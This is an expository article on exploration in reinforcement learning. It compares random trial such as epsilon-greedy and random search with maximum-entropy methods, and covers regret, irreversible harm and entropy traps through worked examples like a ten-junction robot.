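# Controlled exploration in AI systems, compared with random search and maximum-entropy exploration

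## What exploration is and what a trial can cost

In machine learning, exploration means taking an action partly to learn what it does, and not only for the reward it is likely to bring. A program that learns to play a game, route network traffic or steer a robot has to explore, because at the start it does not know which actions are good and is not given the right answers. It can choose trials at random, spread them evenly, or look for the ones it would learn most from. It can also rule out trials that might do too much damage. Exploration is controlled when the learner chooses its trials deliberately and keeps their possible harm within a stated limit.

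Reinforcement learning is the field that studies such learners. *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996) describes its problem as the one an agent faces when it must learn how to behave by trial and error in a dynamic environment.

### Agents, rewards and policies

The agent is whatever makes the choices, and the environment is everything it acts on. At each step the agent is in some state, such as a robot's position or the arrangement of pieces on a board. It takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the immediate result. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state, and this rule may be random. Many tasks are divided into episodes, such as games of chess. When an episode ends, the agent starts afresh.

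The agent tries to maximise the return, the sum of the rewards still to come. Researchers usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, so that the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview*, gives the example that with γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for 0.86.

The action value, or Q-value, of an action in a state is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. Reward and value often come apart. A move that earns nothing may have a high value because of where it leads, and the values under the best possible policy make the link explicit:

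Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ max Q*(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the next state, E denotes the average over possible outcomes, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. If the agent knew these values, it would take the action with the highest one, but it has to estimate them from experience. Its estimate for an action it has never taken is a guess.

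### Two slot machines and the meaning of regret

The simplest setting in which exploration matters has a single state. Researchers call it a bandit, after the "one-armed bandit", a nickname for the slot machine. A player must choose among several slot machines with unknown payout rates. Suppose there are two machines, and the left one pays a coin on 50 percent of plays and the right one on 60 percent.

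Suppose the player tries each machine once and then always plays the one with the better record so far. This is exploitation, acting on current knowledge to collect the most reward. One player in five will see the left machine pay and the right machine fail (0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2). That player never tries the right machine again, because its average stays at zero while the left machine's average, after one payout, always stays above zero. The player loses a tenth of a coin per play on average, forever, and never discovers the mistake, because further plays improve only the estimate of the left machine.

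A player who explores forever also does badly. By always alternating between the machines, the player learns the payout rates very precisely but never uses them, which costs 50 coins in every 1,000 plays. The dilemma between exploring and exploiting is that exploring uses up plays that could have gone to earning, but a player who stops exploring too soon may earn less for the rest of the game.

Regret puts a number on the loss. It is the reward an agent loses, compared with a stated reference policy, while it learns. In a bandit the usual reference is a player who picks the best machine every time, so that after T plays

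R(T) = T · μ* − E[ r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T ]

where μ* is the average payout of the best machine. What theorists mostly ask is how fast R(T) grows. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes sublinear regret as a reasonable aim, which means that regret grows more slowly than the number of plays and the average loss per play shrinks towards zero.

If the player alternates between the two machines for the first 100 of 1,000 plays and then stays with whichever has paid more, the 50 plays on the left machine cost 5 coins on average. There is a roughly 16 percent chance that the left machine will be ahead by luck, and that mistake costs 90 coins on average over the other 900 plays. Expected regret is therefore about 19 coins. With 10,000 plays, the player can alternate for the first 1,000, which costs 50 coins on average and reduces the chance of a wrong choice to below one in a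 thousand. Expected regret rises to about 51 coins, but the loss per play falls from 0.019 to 0.005 coins. More exploration is therefore worthwhile when the player has more plays left in which to use what it reveals.

People seem to explore more when they have more choices ahead of them. In *Value-free random exploration is linked to impulsivity*, Dubois and Hauser (2022) had 580 people pick apples from three trees, with bigger apples counting for more. People could pick once in some rounds and six times in others. On the first pick, they chose the tree with the best record 42 percent of the time in six-pick rounds, compared with 52 percent in one-pick rounds, and they turned more to trees they had never sampled. This made the first apple smaller, but the average apple over all six picks was bigger than in one-pick rounds.

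Researchers call this kind of regret cumulative because it counts everything a learner does wrong while learning. Simple regret, as Murphy explains, counts only how far the final choice falls short of the best one. A team that trains an agent in a simulator may not care how badly it plays there, as long as the final policy is good. The right measure depends on whether the trials themselves affect anyone.

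### Reward forgone and harm

The slot-machine player learns about the machines by giving up coins he could have won. A trial ordinarily means losing some reward in this way, and later success can make up for the loss if the player finds a better machine early. Some trials also cause harm. Murphy mentions both online advertising and clinical trials as applications of the bandit model, and the same mathematics fits both. An advertisement that nobody clicks loses a little revenue, but a treatment that fails harms a patient, and better care for later patients doesn't undo that harm.

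Because of this sort of harm, trying everything to see what works is poor advice outside games and simulators. A drone cannot crash thousands of times in the real world to learn to fly, as Bista (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning*, and a network controller cannot overload a live network to find out what happens. Some of this damage only costs money, but the worst comes from irreversible errors, which no later good behaviour can make up for. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses "catastrophe" for any irreparable harm, including a crashed robotic vehicle or a serious medical error as well as disasters that affect a whole society.

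Harm needs a separate account because regret covers it only partly, even when the designer enters it as a large negative reward. When rewards are summed, gains elsewhere can offset the harm, so the designer has in effect set an amount of reward that makes the harm acceptable. An agent that learns about penalties only by receiving them also has to cause the harm at least once to find out that it is bad.

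*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one for each time step on the way. A direct route takes 10 steps but leads through a crowd, where on each trip there is a 1 percent chance that someone destroys the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe route 80, but a robot that always takes the direct route will almost surely be destroyed eventually. On average it completes 99 deliveries first, worth 8,910 points in total, and a robot on the safe route passes that total on its 112th trip. The average per trip is misleading because it leaves out the points a robot can no longer earn once it is destroyed.

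Losses can also be hard to recover from even when no single loss is fatal. Baumann and colleagues discuss a game in which a player stakes everything on each coin toss, gaining 50 percent on heads and losing 40 percent on tails. On average, the player's wealth grows by 5 percent a round. But one head and one tail, in either order, turn 100 into 90. Over many rounds, almost every player goes broke, while a tiny fraction get so rich that the average keeps growing. Agents trained on this game with a standard algorithm lost less than players who stake everything, but they still finished with less than they started with.

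Much of the theory of exploration excludes such cases, because its guarantees typically assume that the environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent can get from any state back to any other. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, describe this informally as the condition that "any mistake can be forgiven eventually", and object that most physical systems would break before an agent had explored them to any useful extent. According to Plaut and colleagues, the assumption is either that no action has permanent effects or that somebody resets the agent at the start of every episode. Under either form, a low average loss is a sensible goal. Without them, an agent can achieve sublinear regret and still make mistakes of any size, as long as they become rare enough for the average loss to fall.

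The proofs depend on this assumption, as an example in Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows. An agent has two actions. In one possible world, the first action leads to a reward of 0 for ever and the second to a reward of 1 for ever. In another possible world, the rewards are swapped. The agent cannot tell which world it is in without acting, and once it has acted it cannot reverse its choice. Whatever policy it follows, its regret grows in proportion to time in at least one of the two worlds. Choosing the trial more carefully does not help. The agent needs either a way back or some source of knowledge other than trying. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) says that much of the field "assumes away the problem" by studying only ergodic environments.

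### Deliberate, random and impulsive acts

People rarely learn a dangerous skill by trying everything. Moldovan and Abbeel describe a novice with a radio-controlled helicopter who spins up the blades until the machine barely lifts, then quickly puts it down again. After a few such hops, the novice tries the roll and rudder controls, but always so low that switching off would still land the helicopter safely. The pilot chooses each trial deliberately, based on what is still unknown and, in this case, also on the harm a wrong guess would do.

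In a random trial, the agent picks an action by chance, regardless of what it already knows, so an action it has tried a thousand times is as likely to come up as one it has never tried. The decision to randomise can still be deliberate, since an engineer may decide in advance that one action in twenty will be random, and may have good reasons for that figure.

An impulsive agent acts on its first inclination without weighing alternatives. From outside, an impulsive act can look like a random one, since both may land on an option that the agent has every reason to think bad. Over many choices, however, uniform random selection eventually tries every option, while an impulsive agent repeats its habits and never tries options outside them. An impulsive act also isn't meant to teach the agent anything, though the agent may learn from it by accident.

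Dubois and Hauser measured how closely random exploration is related to impulsiveness in people. They give the example of someone who has enjoyed chocolate ice cream three times and disliked spinach ice cream once, but now orders spinach. Other choices would be better for both enjoyment and discovery, so choices like this suggest what they call value-free random exploration, which ignores all available knowledge. In the apple game, people who scored higher on a standard impulsiveness questionnaire tended to make more such choices. The correlation was only 0.17, which accounts for about 3 percent of the variation between people, and it fell to 0.12 after adjusting for age and IQ. *Exploration heuristics decrease during youth* reports a somewhat stronger correlation, 0.26, between the same behaviour and symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder in young people.

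The apple game helps distinguish the two, because people picked the known bad tree more often when they had six picks ahead (5.0 percent of the time) than when they had one (3.9 percent). Even this crude kind of trial became more common when people had time to use what they learned. The more impulsive participants picked the bad tree more often in both conditions. With only one pick, no later choice could benefit, so picking the bad tree is hard to call exploration.

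### Ten junctions

One example can illustrate most of these distinctions. A robot has to pass ten junctions in a row to reach a goal. Each junction has two doors, one of which leads onward. The other ends the attempt and returns the robot to the start, except at junction 7, where it opens onto a stairwell and the fall destroys the robot. The doors look alike, and the layout is the same on every attempt. The robot can detect which junction it has reached, but it starts with no information about which doors lead onward.

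The junctions are the states, the choice of door is the action, and an attempt is an episode. The robot receives a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) measures regret in each episode as the difference between the reward the best policy would have earned and the reward the learner could expect to earn. By that measure, a wrong door at junction 3 loses the reward for one attempt, while a wrong door at junction 7 loses it for that attempt and every later one.

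The robot can choose doors in four broad ways. Random trial leaves some or all of the choices to chance. Its most common rule, epsilon-greedy, takes the action that looks best most of the time and a random one otherwise. Maximum-entropy exploration spreads the robot's choices, or its visits to different places, as evenly as it can, and entropy is a measure of that evenness. Directed exploration picks the door whose result is most uncertain or from which the robot would learn the most. Risk-limited exploration allows a trial only if its possible harm stays within a limit set in advance.

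How well a trial is targeted is separate from how safe it is. A robot that always chooses the least familiar door would open the one onto the stairs at junction 7, where it could fall, while a robot that never leaves the start is safe but learns nothing.

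## Random trial and why it is poorly targeted

The simplest way to make an agent explore is to have it choose some of its actions at random. In epsilon-greedy, the agent does this with probability ε at each step, giving each of its A available actions an equal chance. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest estimated value. The random choice can also land on that action, so each of the other actions has a probability of ε/A. For example, if ε is 0.05 and a robot has two doors to choose from, it takes the door it thinks is worse on one visit in forty, on average.

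Epsilon-greedy needs a list of actions, but a steering wheel can take any position in a range. For such cases engineers use Gaussian action noise. The policy proposes a value, say a steering angle of 10 degrees, and the program adds a random number from a bell curve centred on zero. If the curve's standard deviation σ is 2 degrees, about two thirds of the angles tried will lie between 8 and 12 degrees. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Dann, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) gives the probability of trying action a in state s as proportional to exp(−(a − π(s))² / 2σ²), where π(s) is the policy's proposal.

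Under both rules, the agent plays an episode, adds the results to its data, re-estimates the action values and plays again. Dann and colleagues note that such rules use only these estimates and no measure of how uncertain they are.

With a fixed ε, the agent also never stops losing reward to random exploration. In the example of the two slot machines that pay on 50 and 60 percent of plays, a player with ε set to 0.1 still plays the worse machine 5 percent of the time, even when he knows which is better. That costs him 50 coins over 10,000 plays and 500 over 100,000, so regret grows in proportion to the number of plays. Engineers often lower ε as the agent learns, but they have to decide how fast without knowing how much it has left to discover.

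### Random settings and random policies

Engineers can also choose whole designs at random. Before training a neural network, an engineer has to choose its hyperparameters, which are settings such as the size of each learning step. In random search, the engineer draws a random value for each setting from a range, trains a network with those values, and scores it on data set aside for scoring. The engineer repeats this many times and keeps the best network.

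Suppose that a fraction p of the possible combinations counts as good. One draw misses them with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws all miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one hit is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Sixty random draws have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of including at least one of the best 5 percent of combinations, whether there are two settings or two hundred. But that is the best 5 percent within the ranges the engineer chose, and if good combinations are very rare, most of that 5 percent may be mediocre. A 95 percent chance of hitting the best 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 draws.

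The usual alternative to random search used to be a grid, which tries every combination of a few chosen values. *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra and Bengio, 2012) explains why a grid does badly when few settings matter. If only one of two settings affects the result, a three-by-three grid tests three values of that setting three times each, while nine random draws test nine different values. With seven settings and four values for each, a grid has 16,384 points and still tests only four values of any one setting.

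Bergstra and Bengio tuned seven settings of a small neural network on eight image-classification tasks. Random searches of 8 trials matched or beat grids that averaged 100 trials. Only one to four settings mattered much on any one task, and apart from the learning rate, they differed from task to task, so nobody could have designed one good grid for all the tasks in advance. On a harder problem with 32 settings, random search equalled an expert's mixture of grids and hand-tuning on four of seven data sets, beat it on one, and did worse on two.

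More recent theory shows how quickly the advantage fades as more settings matter. In *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, Lourie, He and Cho (2025) found that near the best settings, the error rises roughly with the square of the distance from them. If γ is the number of settings that effectively matter, the chance that a random draw comes within a small gap g of the best possible score is proportional to g^(γ/2), leaving aside noise between training runs. Halving the gap therefore takes 2^(γ/2) times as many draws, which is twice as many if two settings matter, 32 times if ten do, and 1,024 times if twenty do. Lourie and colleagues trained 1,024 networks for each of three tasks, including one with a small language model, and their formula closely matched how random search actually progressed.

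The same idea works on the numbers inside a policy. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) used policies that compute the action by multiplying the state by a matrix M. Their program draws a random matrix δ of the same size and runs one episode with M nudged in the direction of δ and another with M nudged the opposite way. It then moves M towards the version that earned more reward, by an amount proportional to the difference, averaged over several random directions.

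With a few refinements, such as dropping the least promising directions, this method matched the best results at the time on a standard set of simulated walking robots, and it used at least 15 times less computation than the fastest competing method. But its results varied a lot. Mania and colleagues repeated the training a hundred times on the hardest robot, changing only the random draws. Half of the runs reached a good score within 21 minutes, but the method often produced policies that did not earn high rewards reliably.

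Policy search can compete with action noise partly because it makes fewer random choices. Action noise draws a new random number for every motor at every step, while policy search draws its random numbers only once per episode. *Exploration in Action Space* (2020) compares the two on a problem where action noise searches randomly in 6,000 dimensions and policy search in 17.

### The case for leaving it to chance

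Random trial needs no model of the environment and only a few lines of code. It is also easy to run in parallel because no trial depends on another's result, so a hundred computers can run a hundred trials at once without making the search any worse. Google's *Quasi-random search*, part of a guide to tuning neural networks, makes this point about all search methods that do not adapt to their results. Bergstra and Bengio add that if some of the computers fail, the engineer can ignore the missing trials, whereas a grid would have holes.

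Random search uses no theory of where good results lie, so a wrong theory cannot mislead it. Google warns that a method that learns from its early trials may neglect a good region after a few unlucky results there. The engineer may then conclude that the region is bad. Dubois and Hauser similarly argue that people can benefit from ignoring their beliefs when those beliefs are wrong or the world has changed.

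Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto (2020), in *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration*, credit epsilon-greedy with two other advantages. First, it gives every sequence of actions some chance of occurring, so it never rules out a solution. Classical proofs that an agent will eventually learn the best policy rely on this. Second, the exploration rule stays the same whatever the agent learns. When a method's estimates guide its exploration, bad estimates can lead to bad exploration, which makes the estimates worse. These advantages help explain why engineers still use epsilon-greedy widely, and it works well in many tasks.

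### When only one sequence pays

An agent that acts at random will eventually try every sequence of actions, but this can take too long to be useful. If an episode has T steps and the agent chooses from A actions at each step, there are Aᵀ possible sequences. If only one of them earns a reward, the agent finds it with probability 1/Aᵀ in each episode, and needs Aᵀ episodes on average. With two actions, that is 1,024 episodes for ten steps and more than a million for twenty. With four actions and twenty steps, it is about a trillion.

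Researchers call this kind of problem a combination lock, and *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) traces it back at least to work by Koenig and Simmons. Epsilon-greedy can run into the same problem, even though it normally leaves only some actions to chance. If the agent starts with all its value estimates at zero and breaks ties at random, every action is random until the first reward. *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses this argument to show that such an agent needs at least 2ᵀ episodes on average when there are two actions. An agent that gets nine of ten steps right receives the same zero reward as one that fails at the first, so its estimates do not change.

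The odds are worse if the agent has come to prefer the wrong actions, for instance because they give a small reward. It then takes each right action with probability ε/A, and all T of them with probability (ε/A)ᵀ. With ε at 0.05, two actions and ten steps, that is about 1 in 10¹⁶. Dann and colleagues prove upper bounds on how long epsilon-greedy can take, which also grow as (A/ε)ᵀ in the worst case. The bounds are much smaller when a better policy is only a few steps away from the current one.

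If an agent could observe only the final reward, no method could do much better than random trial on a combination lock, because any method would have to try half the sequences on average. In most such problems, though, the agent can see how far it got. The robot at the ten junctions knows which junction it has reached. Without the stairwell, it would make at most ten mistakes if it never reopened a door that had ended an attempt, so it would reach the goal by its eleventh attempt. A robot that acts at random needs 1,024 attempts on average because it ignores this information. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* likewise criticizes random trial in general for repeatedly trying actions that the agent already has good reason to think inferior.

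The stairwell at junction 7 makes the odds much worse. In any one attempt, the random robot reaches the goal only if it picks the right door ten times, which has a probability of 1/2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. It falls if it picks the right door six times and then the wrong one, which has a probability of 1/2⁷, or 1 in 128. Every other attempt ends back at the start with nothing changed. A fall is therefore eight times as likely as reaching the goal, and the robot reaches the goal before it falls with probability

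(1/1,024) / (1/1,024 + 1/128) = 1/9

On average one or the other happens after about 114 attempts, and in eight cases out of nine it is the fall.

A robot that reaches the goal by luck can still fall on a later attempt. Suppose it has learned all ten doors and goes on using epsilon-greedy with ε at 0.05. It now gets past the first six junctions on 86 percent of attempts, but at junction 7 it still takes the wrong door, onto the stairs, one time in forty. On average, it will fall after 47 attempts, having reached the goal about 36 times. The engineer can prevent this by setting ε to zero once the robot knows the way, but that ends exploration. A smaller ε makes random steps onto the stairs rarer, but it makes all other random steps rarer in the same proportion.

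### Repeating a random action

Random trial is poorly targeted partly because successive random actions tend to cancel out. In an open room, an agent that moves in one of four directions at random mostly stays near where it started. The chance that ten moves in a row go the same way is 1 in 262,144.

Dabney and colleagues propose a small fix to epsilon-greedy. When the agent takes a random action, it also draws a random duration n and repeats the action for n steps. The probability of n is proportional to 1/n², so 61 percent of random actions last one step and about 6 percent last ten or more. Most detours are short, but the agent sometimes crosses the room. Ecologists have used a similar model, the Lévy flight, to describe how animals search for food when they do not know where it is.

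The repair improved learning on four small problems with rare rewards. Dabney and colleagues also tested it on 57 Atari video games with an agent called R2D2. The agent's average shortfall relative to human players dropped by about a quarter, from 0.102 to 0.077, mostly because it improved on games in which rewards are hard to find.

Repetition helps only if the same action keeps being useful. If the correct door is on the left at all ten junctions, a robot that explores this way reaches the goal on at least 3 percent of its attempts, compared with 0.1 percent for independent random choices. But if the correct door is on the left at the first six junctions and on the right at the seventh, a long run of left doors takes the robot onto the stairs, and it falls on at least 4 percent of attempts, compared with 0.8 percent with independent choices. Dabney and colleagues expect their method to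 do worse than ordinary epsilon-greedy in mazes with frequent turns and in rooms with "mines" that end the episode. They also mention agents that waste thousands of steps walking into a wall.

### Randomised experiments

A randomised experiment also uses chance, but for a different purpose. In a clinical trial, researchers choose the treatments in advance, usually after laboratory work and smaller studies, and fix the number of patients and the outcome they will measure. They use chance only to decide which patient gets which treatment. Apart from the treatment, the groups then differ only by luck, so researchers can attribute a large enough difference in outcomes to the treatment.

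Suppose a drug raises the recovery rate from 30 to 40 percent among severely ill patients and from 70 to 80 percent among mildly ill ones. There are 500 patients of each kind, and doctors give the drug to 80 percent of the severe cases but only 20 percent of the mild ones. Of the patients who take the drug, 48 percent recover, compared with 62 percent of those who don't. The drug looks harmful because sicker people are more likely to take it. If a coin toss decides who gets the drug, about 60 percent recover with it and 50 percent without it, and this 10-point difference is the drug's true effect.

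An agent's random actions can bring the same benefit. If a program that recommends treatments makes one in twenty recommendations at random, analysts can use those cases to measure effects without the distortion caused by how it usually chooses. But random trial, as in epsilon-greedy, can select any option, including those that earlier results have shown to be bad. In a well-run experiment, people first exclude the options they know to be harmful, then assign the rest at random.

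### Random choice and impulsiveness in people

In Dubois and Hauser's apple-picking study, every participant played 200 rounds with one pick and 200 with six, in mixed order. The researchers set the number of picks in each round, so they can attribute the extra exploration in six-pick rounds to the additional picks. They could not assign people to be impulsive, so the link between impulsiveness and random choice is only a correlation.

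Dubois and Hauser registered their hypotheses and methods before collecting the main data, and chose a sample of 580 to have a 95 percent chance of detecting a correlation as small as 0.15. At the start of each round, participants saw up to three apples from each tree, and a tree with one small apple served as the known bad option. The researchers then fitted mathematical models to the choices. The best model combined a strategy that weighs uncertainty, a bonus for trees nobody had sampled, and a share of purely random choices. That share works exactly like ε, and it averaged 10 percent in one-pick rounds and 13 percent in six-pick rounds.

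The questionnaire that gave the overall correlation of 0.17 has three parts. The correlation was strongest, at 0.20, for the part about acting without thinking. The parts about poor concentration and lack of planning showed no reliable correlation after the researchers adjusted for age and IQ. Impulsive people also gave no more weight to novelty or uncertainty than others did. Combining several questionnaires into one measure of impulsiveness raised the correlation to 0.26, or 0.20 after the same adjustment, which accounts for only 4 to 7 percent of the variation between people.

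A random choice in the model may not be an attempt to explore, since a participant whose attention lapses will also sometimes pick the bad tree. Dubois and Hauser tried to screen out careless players by excluding and replacing 77 people, some because their first picks took less than 1.5 seconds on average. That rule may also have removed some of the most impulsive people, which would make the link look weaker than it is. The participants were adults living in the UK who had signed up for online studies and rated their own impulsiveness. The researchers call for further work with patients with a clinical diagnosis.

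## Maximum-entropy exploration

Maximum-entropy methods reward an agent for spreading its choices or its visits evenly. For options with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

If a robot picks each of two doors half the time, the entropy of its choice is 0.69, using natural logarithms. The entropy falls to 0.33 if it picks one door 90 percent of the time, and to zero if it always picks the same door. With n options, the highest possible entropy is log n, which the robot reaches by picking each option with equal probability.

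Policy entropy applies this formula to the actions an agent might take in a given state, and state entropy applies it to the states the agent visits. One can be high while the other is low. In the example of the ten junctions, leaving out the stairwell for now, a robot that tosses a coin at every junction has the highest possible policy entropy, but half of its visits are to junction 1 and only about one in a thousand is to junction 10. Its state entropy is 1.38, compared with a maximum of 2.30 for ten junctions. A robot that always takes the correct door has a policy entropy of zero, but it visits all ten junctions equally often, so its state entropy is the highest possible.

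### A bonus for varied actions

Policy entropy usually enters as a bonus on top of the reward. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, train an agent to maximise the expected sum, over all steps, of

r(s, a) + α · H(π(·|s))

where π(·|s) stands for the probabilities that the policy gives to the actions in state s. The number α, or temperature, sets how much reward the agent will give up for more varied behaviour. At zero, only the reward counts. Engineers use similar bonuses well beyond robotics, including in the training of language models.

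The best policy for this objective is a Boltzmann policy, in which the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value:

π(a|s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a) / α)

Here Q is a "soft" action value, which counts future entropy bonuses as well as future rewards. Suppose two actions have soft values of 1 and 0. The agent takes the better one 73 percent of the time if α is 1, almost always if α is 0.1, and 52 percent of the time if α is 10. Unlike epsilon-greedy, a Boltzmann policy chooses an action less often the lower its estimated value, and it chooses actions with equal estimates equally often. Both methods ignore how uncertain those estimates are.

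*Soft Actor-Critic*, the algorithm that carries this idea into large problems, first appeared in a paper of that name (2018). It trains one neural network, the actor, to represent the policy, and two others, the critics, to estimate soft action values. The later version by Haarnoja and colleagues repeats these steps:

1. The agent draws an action from the actor's probabilities, carries it out, and stores the state, action, reward and next state in a memory.
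2. The program draws a batch of stored steps, old ones included. For each step it computes the target r + γ · (Q(s′, a′) − α log π(a′|s′)), where a′ is an action that the actor would now take in the next state, and moves the critics' estimates towards the target. The term −α log π(a′|s′) is the entropy bonus, because its average is α times the entropy.
3. The program adjusts the actor to favour actions for which Q(s, a) − α log π(a|s) is high.
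4. It raises α if the actor's average entropy is below a preset level and lowers α if the entropy is above it.

Value estimates tend to be too high, so the program uses the lower of the two critics' estimates. It also computes the targets from slowly changing copies of the critics, which makes training more stable. Step 4 removes some of the guesswork in choosing α, because the right value depends on the scale of the rewards. If all the rewards become ten times larger, α must also become ten times larger to keep the same policy. The rule fixes only the average entropy, so the agent can still act precisely in some states and vary its actions in others.

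Reusing old data lets the agent learn from fairly few trials. Haarnoja and colleagues taught a small four-legged robot to walk in about 400 episodes, or two hours, on a real floor without a simulator. It had practised only on flat ground, but afterwards it walked up and down a slope, pushed through a pile of wooden blocks and stepped down stairs. People had to set it upright when it fell in training. Haarnoja and colleagues point out that too many falls would eventually damage the robot. The algorithm itself sets no limit on falls, and the researchers rely on fast learning to keep the number down.

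### A reward for going where the agent rarely goes

State entropy gives an agent something to do before anyone has defined a reward. Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, look for a policy that maximises

H(d) = −Σ d(s) log d(s)

where d(s) is the share of its time that the agent spends in state s, with later steps counting for less.

The method starts with any policy and runs it to estimate d(s), the share of time the agent spends in each state s. It then gives each state a reward that is higher the less often the agent goes there. Apart from constants, this reward is −log d(s), so a state that takes up half the agent's time has a reward of 0.7 and one that takes up 1 percent has a reward of 4.6. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains a new policy to collect these rewards. The program adds the new policy to a mixture with a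 small weight, scales down the weights of the older policies, and estimates d again for the whole mixture. The cycle then repeats. To use the mixture, the agent draws one policy at the start of an episode and follows it to the end.

The agent keeps a mixture of policies because each new policy goes where the earlier ones rarely went. If a building has an east wing and a west wing, a policy that goes east makes the west more rewarding, so the next policy goes west. An agent that kept only the latest policy would alternate between the wings, while the mixture covers both. Following one policy for a whole episode also keeps the agent's steps from cancelling out, as independent random steps do.

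Hazan and colleagues prove that the mixture comes within any chosen distance ε of the highest possible state entropy. With S states, A actions and a fixed discount factor, the number of episodes needed grows roughly as S²A/ε³ + S³/ε⁶. This number is large, but it grows far more slowly than the number of action sequences. Going from ten junctions to twenty multiplies S³ by 8 and the number of sequences by 1,024. The proof assumes that the agent can return to the start after every episode.

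Counting visits works only when the agent can return to exactly the same state. A robot with a camera hardly ever sees the same image twice, so engineers estimate state entropy from distances. They take a sample of visited states and measure how far each one is from its k-th nearest neighbour in the sample, where k is often small. A long distance means the agent has rarely been in that region, and the average logarithm of the distances gives an estimate of the entropy. The program then rewards the agent for reaching states that are far from their neighbours.

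Distances between states become less informative as the states get more complex. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Ashlag, Koren and colleagues, 2025) notes that with n sampled episodes and D dimensions, the error of the state entropy estimate shrinks as n^(−1/D), while the error of an estimated average return shrinks as n^(−1/2). In ten dimensions, halving the error takes 1,024 times as many episodes for state entropy, compared with four times as many for the return. Engineers therefore compress the states first, with either a trained network or a fixed random one, as *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) describes. The agent then spreads its visits evenly only over the features that remain.

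Later work also tries to make the exploration policy easier to use or to find it with less computation. *Task-Agnostic Exploration via Policy Gradient of a Non-Parametric State Entropy Estimate* (2020) argues that a mixture of policies suits only tasks with episodes, and instead trains a single policy using nearest-neighbour entropy estimates. Kulkarni (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts*, avoids the repeated runs that other methods need to estimate how often each state is visited. So far, that method has been tested only in grid worlds where every action has a fixed result.

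### What evenness buys

The best argument for maximizing state entropy applies to an agent that does not yet know its task. Suppose a robot will later have to find an object in an unknown one of 100 rooms. If it divides its visits unevenly, at least one room gets less than 1 percent of them, and the object may be there. Visiting every room equally often therefore gives the best worst-case result. *Task-Agnostic Exploration* makes this argument in terms of regret and concludes that a policy with uniform coverage is a very general starting point for reaching unknown goals.

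An entropy bonus can also help an agent keep several solutions. When two routes look equally good, an ordinary agent may settle on one, while an entropy bonus rewards the agent for keeping both. Haarnoja and colleagues count this among the main advantages of policy entropy, and Ashlag and colleagues tested whether it helps when the environment changes. They trained agents to cross an empty grid, then blocked part of it with a large wall. Agents with a state-entropy bonus reached the goal clearly more often than agents with only a policy-entropy bonus or none. The same happened when a simulated robot arm had to push a puck around a new wall. With small obstacles scattered over the grid, both bonuses helped, and policy entropy did slightly better.

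Ashlag and colleagues attribute the difference to where each bonus adds variety. Policy entropy tends to add small deviations along one main route, which is enough to get around a small obstacle. State entropy spreads the agent's visits over several routes, so one may remain open when a wall blocks another. The comparison was reasonably fair, because each kind of agent received the strongest bonus that reduced its performance on the original task by less than 5 percent.

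The benefit depends on good estimates, however. When the program estimated state entropy from only a few episodes at a time, the agents could do worse than those with policy entropy alone. With only one episode per estimate, an agent gets the most entropy by always taking the same long detour, which passes through more states, rather than by keeping several routes open. The agents performed about equally well on the original task either way, so an engineer would notice the problem only by blocking the route.

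### Entropy traps

Soft values include future bonuses, so an agent with a policy-entropy bonus favours states in which many actions are acceptable. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) shows how this can ruin a policy. In its example, an agent picks a number between −1 and 1. A negative number takes it to a good state and any other number to a doomed one. The agent then picks a second number from the same range. In the good state, a number between −0.1 and 0.1 earns +1 and anything else earns −20. In the doomed state, every number earns −1. The agent should therefore pick a negative number first and then one close to zero.

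Zhang and colleagues set α to 1 and γ to 0.99. When actions come from a continuous range, the entropy of an even spread is the logarithm of the range's width, which is negative for widths below 1. In the doomed state the agent can use the full width of 2, because nothing it does makes any difference. In the good state it has to stay within a width of 0.2 to avoid the −20. Seen from the start, the two soft values are

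good state: 0.99 × (1 + log 0.2) = −0.603

doomed state: 0.99 × (−1 + log 2) = −0.304

The good state has 2 more reward, but the doomed state has log 10, or about 2.3, more entropy, so an exact Boltzmann policy would go to the doomed state 57 percent of the time. Almost all soft actor-critic runs ended in the doomed state, because the policy was a single bell curve, which settled in the middle of the wrong half. Zhang and colleagues also ran proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm, without an entropy bonus, and it learned to choose the good state.

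More exploration would not help the agent, since it has already found the policy that maximizes its objective. Lowering α below about 0.87 would help, because the difference in reward would then outweigh the difference in entropy. But Zhang and colleagues prove that for any α, some reward in the doomed state recreates the trap. They also describe how to add such traps to any environment with continuous actions without changing which policy earns the most reward. In the modified environment, the policy with the best soft value earns as little as the worst policy in the original.

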